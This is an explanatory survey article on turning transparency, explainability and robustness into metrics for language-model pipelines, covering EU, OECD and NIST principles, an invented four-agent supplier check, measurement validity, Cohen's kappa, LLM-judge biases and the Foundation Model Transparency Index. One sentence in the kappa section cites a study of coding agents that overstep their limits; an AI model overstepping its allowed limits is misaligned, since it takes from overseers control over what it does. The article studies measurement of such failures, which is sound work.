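# Transparency, explainability and robustness as metrics for trustworthy AI in language-model pipelines

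## The three properties and the systems they are applied to

Governments, standards bodies and researchers use "trustworthy AI" to mean AI systems that work as intended, that people can inspect and question, and that stay within the law and accepted ethical norms. Lists of requirements for such systems vary, but the most influential ones include transparency, explainability and robustness. Most of those who wrote the lists had simpler systems in mind, but people now ask for the same three properties in systems built around large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive.

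### Where the principles come from

The phrase "trustworthy AI" entered official policy on 8 April 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). An open consultation on the first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it. Two of these are transparency, and technical robustness and safety. The other five cover human control, privacy and data handling, fair treatment of different groups, social and environmental effects, and accountability. In July 2020 the group added a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves.

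Six weeks after the European guidelines, ministers of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not legally binding, but countries that sign up make a political commitment to it, and by May 2024 the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU. The OECD has revised the text twice. In 2023 it widened the definition of an AI system to cover systems that produce "content", which brought in the text and image generators that had appeared since the original version. The OECD reports that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use that definition in their own rules and guidance.

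The American counterpart is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Robustness falls under "valid and reliable", transparency under "accountable and transparent", and explainability under "explainable and interpretable". The other four are safety, security together with resilience, privacy, and fairness. The agency is revising the framework because the White House told it, in a July 2025 plan, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions don't concern the three properties.

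The three texts agree on the words more than on how the words fit together:

| | European Commission | OECD | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A requirement of its own | One principle, shared with explainability | Paired with accountability |
| Explainability | Part of transparency | One principle, shared with transparency | Paired with interpretability |
| Robustness | Paired with safety; includes accuracy and reproducibility | Paired with security and safety | Part of "valid and reliable" |
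| Traceability of data and decisions | Part of transparency | Part of accountability since 2024 | No heading of its own |

A complete log of what a system did counts towards transparency under the EU text and towards accountability under the OECD's. This matters little to policymakers, but it makes scores hard to compare, since two scores called "transparency" may cover different things. None of the three texts sets a pass mark. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, and *Towards a Better Understanding of Evaluating Trustworthiness in AI Systems* (Kemmerzell, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that someone still has to turn such requirements into procedures for checking them.

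### Trustworthiness and trust

Trust is a person's attitude towards something, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing itself. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists broadly agree on this distinction, and also agree that both depend on the task. For example, a programmer may sensibly trust an assistant to rename variables but not to design a login system.

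People's trust in a system can differ from its trustworthiness, leading them to use an unsafe system when they should not or avoid a sound one. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) reserves the term "calibrated" for trust that matches what the system deserves. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) argues against using "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, as some authors do, because a system's trustworthiness is only one of the influences on how much people trust it. A survey of user confidence therefore measures users' attitudes, and a friendlier tone or a tidier screen could raise the result without improving the system.

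Researchers do not use "trustworthiness" consistently. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that some use it for an objective attribute and others for an observer's perception of that attribute. For *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025) read 68 papers closely and collected 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness.

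*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) argues that all trust in AI is trust that some "contract" will hold. The contract is what the system is trusted to do, and nobody can discuss the trust sensibly until it is explicit. Even "I trust the model to be correct" is vague. The paper gives the example of a model that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If its errors are random, it is useless to a loan officer. But if an explanation reveals that the model does much better for some groups of applicants than for others, the loan officer can tell when to rely on it, even though its overall accuracy is the same. On this view, each of the European requirements can serve as a separate contract with its own kind of evidence.

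### What each property means

Transparency is the extent to which people can get the information they need about a system and what it did. This covers both the system itself, including its training data, intended uses and known limits, and particular runs. NIST includes both, and adds that what information is useful depends on who is asking. For example, an engineer wants the log, while someone a system has denied a loan needs enough information to contest the decision, which the OECD explicitly recommends in its AI principles.

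Explainability is how far someone can state the reasons for a particular output correctly and in a form that others understand. These two requirements often conflict, because a fluent account is easy to understand but may be false. NIST uses transparency for "what happened", explainability for "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability for "why" it did so and what the output means for the user. Explainability in the broader sense covers both the "how" and the "why".

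Robustness is the degree to which a system maintains its performance when its inputs, tools or surroundings change. NIST takes its wording from an international standard, which defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Read literally, that definition includes systems that perform consistently badly. The European expert group avoids this problem by including accuracy in the same requirement. NIST treats accuracy separately and warns that it can be in tension with robustness, but expects a robust system to limit harm to people in unexpected settings as well as perform consistently.

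It is tempting to treat the three as one virtue seen from different sides. Some simple cases show why that fails.

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to sort claims and stores every prompt, document and answer. A customer asks why the model marked her claim as suspicious. The insurer can show her exactly what the model received and produced, but nobody can tell her which fact in the forty-page file led to that result.

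A system can be fully explainable without being robust, although a clear explanation makes its brittleness easy to spot. For example, suppose a ten-line program approves a supplier whenever the word "certified" appears on the supplier's website. Anyone can correctly explain each of its decisions in one sentence, but it approves a supplier whose site says "not yet certified" and rejects a sound one whose site is in Portuguese.

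The opposite case, a robust system that isn't transparent, is common in bought-in software. A vendor's model might route customer complaints to the right department for years, despite spelling mistakes, bad scans and half a dozen languages. If the vendor publishes nothing about the model and keeps no logs, the buyer doesn't know how it works.

NIST likewise says that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or secure. It adds, however, that outsiders find it hard to establish whether an opaque system has the other good qualities, and harder still to keep checking as the system changes. The complaint router may well be robust, but its owner has evidence of this only from the complaints received so far.

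### Inside a language-model pipeline

A language-model pipeline is a system in which one or more language-model calls, with search, tools or code, work through a task in steps.

The smallest part of a pipeline is the model call, in which software sends the model a text, called the prompt, and gets a text back. The model builds its answer from tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. For each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, choosing more likely tokens more often. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the next prompt has to include anything that matters from earlier in the task.

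A model's training data ends at some date and normally excludes a company's private files. Many pipelines therefore add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Tool calls can supply more than documents. The model writes a structured request for a web search, calculation or database entry, and ordinary code carries it out and puts the result into the next prompt.

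An agent is a language model that chooses and takes actions of this kind over several steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the US standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), gives much the same description but uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI". By its description, an agent system has at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. A larger system may also have several sub-agents and software that coordinates them. A multi-agent pipeline is a system in which agents with different roles pass work to one another.

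A trace is the stored record of a run, containing its prompts, messages, tool calls and results in order. A full trace shows what passed between the parts of the pipeline, but not what happened inside the model, where billions of numbers turn a prompt into probabilities. This is why the insurer in the earlier case could explain so little despite logging everything.

### A worked example: the supplier check

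An invented pipeline will make the later measures easier to follow. A manufacturer accepts a battery pack only if an accredited laboratory has fire-tested that exact model and the certificate has not expired. Four agents produce a short report for a purchasing officer on whether a given supplier meets this safety rule.

1. The officer types in the supplier's name, the model number of the pack and the text of the rule.
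2. The planner breaks the request into questions. Is there a fire-test certificate for this model? Which laboratory issued it, and does that laboratory hold an accreditation? When does the certificate expire?
3. The researcher takes the questions one at a time. It writes a query for a web search tool, reads the results, opens the pages that look promising and searches again if they do not help. For each question it writes a note with the answer, the passage that supports it and the address of the page.
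4. The writer receives the rule and the notes, but not the pages themselves. It drafts a one-page report that ends in one of three verdicts: the supplier meets the rule, does not meet it, or the evidence does not settle the matter.
5. The checker compares the draft with the rule and the notes. It either approves the report or returns it to the writer with comments, at most twice.
6. The officer receives the report, and the software saves the trace.

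Only the researcher sees web pages. The writer and the checker work from its notes, so if the researcher copies the certificate of a similar model by mistake, neither has the original page that would reveal the error.

### Why methods for classifiers do not carry over

Researchers developed many of the standard measures of explainability and robustness for classifiers. A classifier takes one input *x*, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns one label *f(x)* from a fixed list, which makes measurement simple. Accuracy is the share of test cases in which *f(x)* is the correct label. To test robustness, researchers change the input slightly to *x′* and count how often *f(x′)* still equals *f(x)*. To explain an output, they look for the parts of *x* that pushed the model towards that label.

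The supplier check returns a page of prose instead. Two reports can have hardly a sentence in common and reach the same finding on the same evidence, while two others can differ only in the word "not". Matching text against text will not do, so a person or another language model has to judge whether the reports agree, and the judge makes mistakes too. (The verdict line does behave like a label. But a report can reach the right verdict from the wrong certificate.)

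The intermediate steps can also turn a small change to one input into large changes to several. If the officer rewords the request, the planner may produce different questions, so the researcher will send different queries and the writer will receive different notes. These steps also make the output harder to explain. A method that highlights the most influential words in the writer's prompt might correctly identify the note "no certificate found" but miss the badly worded search that the researcher ran before the writer started.

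Random variation undermines the comparison of *f(x)* with *f(x′)* more directly, because a pipeline often has no single *f(x)*. Even with the same request *x* and surroundings *e*, each run samples a trace from a probability distribution, *P(trace | x, e)*. The surroundings can also change, since a live search engine may return different pages tomorrow. If the verdict changes after someone rewords the request, the rewording may be the cause, or the verdict might have changed anyway. Distinguishing the two requires repeated runs with both wordings, and every run of an agent takes time and costs money.

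Many established explanation methods need access that a buyer of AI does not have. The techniques that Jacovi and colleagues match to the European call for technical explainability include saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output; influence functions, which trace an output back to training examples; and probing, which looks for particular information in a model's internal activity. As researchers usually apply them, these methods need the model's internal numbers, and influence functions also need the training data. Companies that sell access to closed models typically return little besides text. They can also update the model behind a product name, which makes earlier measurements out of date. A manufacturer that builds its supplier check on a model with published weights avoids the access problem but still has to interpret free text produced by a long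 series of partly random steps.

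## How a principle becomes a number

The official texts call for transparency but don't provide a way to measure it. Turning the principle into a number takes several decisions, and reasonable people can make each one differently. Psychologists and political scientists have worked on this problem for decades, because intelligence and ideology can't be measured directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) proposed applying methods from those fields to computer systems.

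Jacobs and Wallach call the property one wants to measure a construct, and the procedure that turns it into a number an operationalisation. They argue that many of the harms described in the literature on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the two, which people overlook when they treat the number as if it were the property.

### From a word to a pass mark

Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier example wants its supplier check to be transparent, and asks two departments to find out whether it is.

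| Step | Purchasing department | Engineering team |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The system should be transparent | The system should be transparent |
| Construct | Buyers can learn how the vendor built the system and what its limits are | An investigator can reconstruct what happened in a given run |
| Observable behaviour | What the vendor publishes | What the software stores |
| Instrument | 40 yes/no questions about the vendor's documents | A script that looks for a log entry for every tool call |
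| Score | 30 of 40, or 75% | 98% of calls |
| Threshold | 70% | 95% |

Both departments report a pass. Neither has miscalculated, but they have measured different things.

Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that it has several meanings, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. They argue that disputes over fairness formulas are often disputes about values, and that people should openly treat them that way. Much the same applies to transparency, because whether a company owes information to its customers, its engineers or the people its system affects is a question of values. Whoever builds a measure can at least write down which meaning they chose.

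The next step is to choose an observable proxy for the construct, which may end up measuring something else. Jacobs and Wallach discuss American health-care models that pick patients for extra support. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but used the cost of care as a proxy. Black patients' care had cost much less than that of white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. The amount of documentation would be a similar proxy for transparency, because a vendor can add more without disclosing any known failures.

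The wording of an instrument can make it unreliable. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers reused SummEval, a standard test of text summaries in which human raters had scored fluency from 1 to 5. Of three later papers that had language models do the rating, one repeated the original definition with irrelevant additions, one wrote its own and one gave none. The scales differed too. The purchasing department's questionnaire has the same weakness. If it asks whether the vendor describes its training data, readers will disagree about whether "public web data" is an adequate description.

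The score may also hide the most important gaps in the log. The engineers' 98% counts all tool calls equally, but the missing 2% could be the searches that failed. The script also counts a call as logged even if the log holds only a page's address, in which case nobody can recover what the researcher agent read once the page has changed.

Neither the 70% nor the 95% threshold follows from the definition of transparency. A defensible threshold would depend on what goes wrong below it, for example how many gaps a log can have before investigations start to fail.

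### Validity and reliability

Measurement reliability is whether a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater applies it. Validity is whether it captures the construct it is said to capture. Jacobs and Wallach introduce the idea of measurement error with a person's height. If *h* is the true height, the *n*th reading is

*ĥₙ = h + εₙ*

where *εₙ* is the error. If the errors are random and average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches *h*. But if the person keeps their shoes on, every reading is too high, and taking more of them doesn't help. Chehbouni and colleagues put the distinction in these terms: random error is a problem of reliability, and systematic error is a problem of validity.

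As an example of an unreliable measure, Jacobs and Wallach cite a model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. It gave a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

Validity is harder to check, and it is always a matter of degree. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, each of which suggests a question about the engineers' log score:

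- Face validity: do the results look plausible? A system with almost no logs shouldn't get 90%.
- Content validity: does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? Counting calls leaves out what the calls returned.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other, already validated measures of the same construct?
- Discriminant validity: does it move with things it ought to be independent of, such as the length of the task?
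- Predictive validity: does it predict related facts that it doesn't include, such as how quickly an investigator finds the cause of a bad report?
- Hypothesis validity: does it bear out what people have good reason to believe about the construct?
- Consequential validity: what happens once people use it? Engineers who must reach 95% may split one call into ten trivial ones.

Language-model benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, often lack evidence that they measure what they are meant to. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical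 tests to compare results. Convenient sources of questions can also distort a test, according to the review. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles larger numbers. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it doesn't cover everything that developers use.

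Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by the concept each was supposed to measure. Two benchmarks for the same concept should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked them differently. Rankings were similar within the reasoning group and within the knowledge group. However, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with each other, so the two groups may not measure separate abilities.

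Scores on BBQ, a well-known bias test, correlated more closely with reasoning ability than with scores on other bias tests. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it is bad at reasoning. BBQ's accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

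A concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made. They did not study transparency, explainability or robustness, but measures of those three would probably not do much better.

### Agreement beyond chance

Many of the scores in this field start with a person or a model putting labels on text. The obvious check on reliability is how often two raters choose the same label. This can mislead badly when one label is very common, because raters who hardly look at the text will still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

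*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Suppose two engineers read 100 traces and mark whether each one contains enough to reconstruct the run. They agree on 86. If each engineer answered yes 50 times, chance would give 50% agreement, and kappa would be 0.36/0.50, or 0.72. If each answered yes 90 times, chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa would fall to 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22, even though raw agreement is still 86%.

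Researchers usually interpret kappa on a 1977 scale, which *LAMUS* (2026), a study of legal texts, reproduces. On this scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". Bean and colleagues measured their own agreement with a close relative of Cohen's kappa, which averaged 0.524 on 46 papers that two reviewers coded separately. So even experts with a shared codebook agreed only moderately on whether a benchmark followed good practice.

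Kappa can also mislead when one label is rare. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human annotators agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.067 because nearly every item was "correct". *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which deals with coding agents that overstep their limits, reports kappas just below zero between a judge model and humans for two rare kinds of violation. With so few violations in the sample, a handful of disagreements is enough to bring kappa down to about zero. This matters for trustworthiness because the failures of most interest are often rare. A low kappa may mean careless raters or just a sample with too few failures, so it's worth reporting the raw counts as well.

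Two raters' scores can correlate perfectly without ever agreeing, as when one rater always gives ten points less than the other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore follows its correlation test with kappa, a measure of agreement, and compares each model's kappa with the 0.801 that human raters reached among themselves.

### What inventories of measures found

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of several attempts to count the existing measures. It classifies 791 measures from 257 computing papers. Fairness accounts for 46.4% of the measures and transparency for 21.1%. Its list of eleven ethical principles has no separate entry for explainability or robustness, and some of the measures it counts under transparency concern the quality of explanations.

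Most of these measures assess one part of a system. Few cover the full system, while 57.3% assess the model and 42.6% its output, with some overlap. In the supplier check, such measures might reveal something about the writer's model or the finished report, but they would miss a fault in what the researcher passes to the writer. Rismani and colleagues also found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced.

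Usable thresholds are even rarer. Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the source papers for those measures discussed where to set a threshold. Typical criteria for transparency were that a good explanation should be "sparse" or "stable", so users must decide how sparse or stable it should be.

The main search covered papers from January 2017 to August 2023, and the team stopped collecting in February 2024, so the figures describe the field before most of the work on agents. The team included only peer-reviewed papers, and coding them took a good deal of judgement.

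*Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape* is closer to language-model pipelines. In it, Helmer, Stein and colleagues looked for metrics that a company could use to monitor such a system in operation. They started with the OECD's online catalogue of metrics and tools for trustworthy AI and added research papers and software documentation. From a search on 14 to 17 April 2025, they examined 59 metrics and kept 43. Of these, 28 serve robustness, 10 explainability and 7 transparency, and one metric can count towards several objectives. They found none for data governance and traceability, although the European guidelines treat traceability as part of transparency.

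These counts overstate how many metrics measure transparency and robustness. Two of the seven transparency metrics, G-Eval and DAG, are general methods for having a language model grade text by any criterion the user writes. Helmer and colleagues credit both with all eight objectives in their table, but neither defines transparency. The robustness count includes metrics for hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. A model can hallucinate under ordinary conditions, so a low rate doesn't show that it copes with changed ones. The team itself assigned objectives to metrics from outside the OECD catalogue. It usually left out proprietary tools because their makers publish too little about them, and it expected its snapshot to become outdated quickly.

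In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) counted 938 tools in the OECD catalogue on 17 July 2025. Transparency was the most common objective, with explainability far behind. Helmer and colleagues report that the catalogue lacks transparency metrics. These findings can both be right because many of the tools are templates, checklists and documentation standards, which help an organisation disclose information without measuring whether anyone can use it. Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's labels, so a tool counts towards transparency if the catalogue lists it that way.

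Earlier reviews found a similar imbalance. Palumbo, Carneiro and Alves (2024), in *Objective metrics for ethical AI*, searched the literature up to June 2023 for metrics that software could compute without human help. They found such metrics in only 12 papers, and most of the metrics measured fairness.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the output or trace of another model. Of the 43 metrics that Helmer and colleagues kept, 19 came from a search specifically for metrics that use an LLM judge, and some of the OECD's metrics use one too. The five metrics offered by the most software tools all depend on an LLM judge.

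In the supplier check, software would send the judge the officer's request, the finished report and a rubric, such as "From 1 to 5, how clearly does the report state which questions remain open?" The judge writes a reply, and the software extracts the number. In other set-ups, the judge picks the better of two answers or checks an answer against a reference. For some metrics, the judge splits an answer into separate claims and counts those that are supported.

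Language-model judges are attractive because text matching fails on free prose, human readers are slow and expensive, and a new metric takes only a paragraph of instructions. This makes it easy to skip the earlier steps, because a judge will return a number for "transparency" even if nobody has defined it. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges often score by a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt, and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. A polished report could therefore score higher on transparency than a clumsy but more candid one.

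Desai and colleagues found some evidence of this on a larger scale. Two benchmarks ranked models more similarly when both relied on an LLM judge. After accounting for this, measuring the same concept didn't make the rankings more similar. The similarity between judge-scored benchmarks may therefore come partly from the judging itself.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarises two documented biases: position bias, where the order of the answers sways the judge, and self-preference, where a judge favours its own output. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias for 21 judges. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and recorded how far the first position's share of wins departed from one half. The result ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash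 had some of the worst position bias, yet both scored at least 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, which means they repeated their mistakes consistently.

The evidence on verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, is contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost none. The correlation between length and verdict stayed below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, and found a strong preference for length in Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40), and a mild preference for brevity in Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12). Norman and colleagues' study also included all three models. The two scales aren't comparable, but the conclusions differ, probably because the studies measured verbosity bias differently. The test with deliberately lengthened answers seems more relevant for anyone worried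 about padded reports.

Raw agreement with human experts can overstate how reliable a language-model judge is. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement of 83% across 13 medical studies, but in one study that reported both figures, 80% raw agreement came with a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.59. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on a popular benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance explains only part of that gap, because the 85% also excludes every pair that the human called a tie. The human labels are an imperfect standard too. Chehbouni and colleagues point to decades of vague instructions and shifting definitions in human rating.

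Yorke (2026) tested repeatability in *Behind Aggregate Scores* by having GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts twice, under identical conditions. She set the "temperature" to zero, which should make a model choose its most probable token every time, although models that run on a provider's servers still vary. The outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100. Kappa was 0.763 between unchanged runs and 0.435 to 0.549 between different judge models.

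Yorke also tried a shorter set of instructions that asked for a verdict without reasoning. This made the judge much more consistent, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun. But it changed 41.6% of the outcomes compared with the original instructions, mostly by producing more ties. Without a set of correct answers, nobody can tell which version is better, even though the shorter one is more consistent. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer judges may be more consistent.

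The consistency of repeated scores varies by task. In *ListQA* (2026), where a judge checks lists of facts, the judge gave 86% to 90% of the items the same score in all five runs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), three gradings of the same output matched exactly in 68.6% of cases. Checking facts against a list probably leaves the judge less discretion.

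A judge with these error rates can often tell a strong system from a weak one. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, found that the variation from its judge was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in its ranking, and recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers. The purchasing officer has a harder problem because she has only one report, so the judge's errors cannot average out. Someone who uses a judge to pass or fail individual reports should run it several times and check a sample by hand.

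### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Even a valid and reliable score can mislead if its name means something else to the reader. "Faithfulness", for example, is among the most widely available metrics in the tools that Helmer and colleagues surveyed, where it means the share of claims in an answer that the supplied sources support. In explainability research, an explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Rismani and colleagues list a related measure called "fidelity", in which researchers hide the features identified as influential in an explanation and see how far the model's performance drops.

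In the supplier check, an explanation can be faithful in one sense but not the other. Suppose the writer approves a battery pack and explains in the report that an accredited laboratory tested it. The researcher's notes fully support this explanation, so evaluation software gives it a "faithfulness" of 100%. But the writer might have approved the pack because the officer called the company "our trusted supplier" in the request, and would have done so whatever the notes contained about the laboratory. The explanation would then be unfaithful in the other sense, because it doesn't give the real reason for the approval.

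Conversely, if the writer guesses an expiry date and labels the date a guess, its explanation is truthful, but the software lowers its score because the notes don't support the date. "Groundedness" is a better name for what the software measures, and leaves "faithfulness" for explanations. A buyer who sees "faithfulness: 97%" on a vendor's dashboard should ask which of the two it measures. It will usually be groundedness, which doesn't show why the system reached its verdict.

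## Scoring what developers disclose

For someone buying AI, transparency usually starts with whatever the vendor has published about its model, and the obvious way to score that is a checklist. In a 2025 review of 28 studies that evaluated transparency, checklists were the most common instrument, with nine studies using one. The best-known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on. All the language models in the supplier check would count.)

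### How the index works

The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), came out in December 2025. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, in three domains:

- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and money.
- 30 "model" indicators cover the model's properties, capabilities, risks and release.
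- 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model, for what, and under which rules.

The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, answering each indicator. The team wrote reports for six more from public documents, helped by an AI agent that searched the same sources. For each company, the agent found information the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information the team had found on an average of 8. People had to check what the agent found, because some of it only looked relevant. The team did not score the other ten companies. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part.

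Two team members then independently scored every indicator for every company and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Initial scores averaged about 31, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.75, a good level for this kind of work.

Companies saw their initial scores and had a week to respond, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. So a score partly reflects how much effort a company puts into dealing with the index, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

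### What earns a point

One indicator covers the size of the training data. To earn the point, a company must give a figure in suitable units, to at least one significant figure, with text, images and other types listed separately. In the *IBM Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), IBM says it trained its models on 12 trillion tokens, and gets the point. In CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 model, OpenAI discloses nothing about the size of its data and gets zero.

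A developer can score zero and still disclose useful information. Another indicator covers whether the company gives some outsiders special access to the model, and how many in each sector. Readers can learn quite a lot from OpenAI's answer about who tested o3 before release. It describes early access for the American and British government AI safety institutes, and the supporting evidence names three private evaluators. OpenAI still scored zero, because the rules require statistics on everyone with such access and the scorers couldn't tell whether the list was complete.

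A company can also earn points while disclosing little. Three indicators cover where a company got new human-made training data, what instructions it gave the workers, and how it paid and protected them. IBM answered that it had acquired no such data, and received all three points. That is reasonable, because the absence of such data is also information, but a company that employs thousands of annotators would have to reveal far more to earn the same points.

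### The December 2025 results

The 13 companies averaged 40.69, compared with 58 for the companies in the 2024 edition and 37 for those in the 2023 edition. The table gives each company's total and the share of points it earned on four subjects.

| Company | Total | Data acquisition | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Report written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | Company |
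| Writer | 72 | 58% | 100% | 40% | 40% | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 22% | 60% | 60% | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% | Index team |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 11% | 20% | 40% | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 11% | 40% | 60% | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 60% | 80% | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 44% | 20% | 20% | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 22% | 20% | 0% | Company |
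| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 11% | 0% | 0% | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | Index team |

Companies disclose the least about the make-up of their training data: its size, languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders can see or rebuild it. They earned 15% of those points on average, and eight companies earned none. They did not do much better on how people use the models (25%), computing power (26%) and the models' impact on the world (29%).

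Companies are most open about terms of use, change logs and rules for acceptable use, which they need for a product launch anyway. Twelve of the 13 companies reported how capable their model was, but only four evaluated its risks before release and published the results at launch. Only two released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the capability tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. This is a serious gap because a model trained on the questions may be reproducing memorized answers.

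No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A journal published the existing paper that year, so it is also cited as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026), with the same results.

### Did companies really become less open?

The 17-point drop can't by itself show that developers became less transparent, because the team had rewritten the test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were modified, merged or split. Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), still treats the lower scores as a real decline.

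Some of the changes made points harder to earn. A company could previously get one by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn, since companies need to name only their five largest data sources and can sometimes get a point by explaining that a supplier holds the missing information.

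Wan and colleagues acknowledged that several things had changed at once, so they narrowed the comparison, first to the nine companies scored in both years. Seven of those scores fell, including Meta's from 60 to 31, Mistral's from 55 to 18 and OpenAI's from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 and Writer from 56. The team then compared individual answers to the unchanged indicators. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power, but neither company disclosed that information in 2025.

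These withdrawals are much better evidence than the averages. They show that some companies now disclose less, but not how much the industry as a whole has changed.

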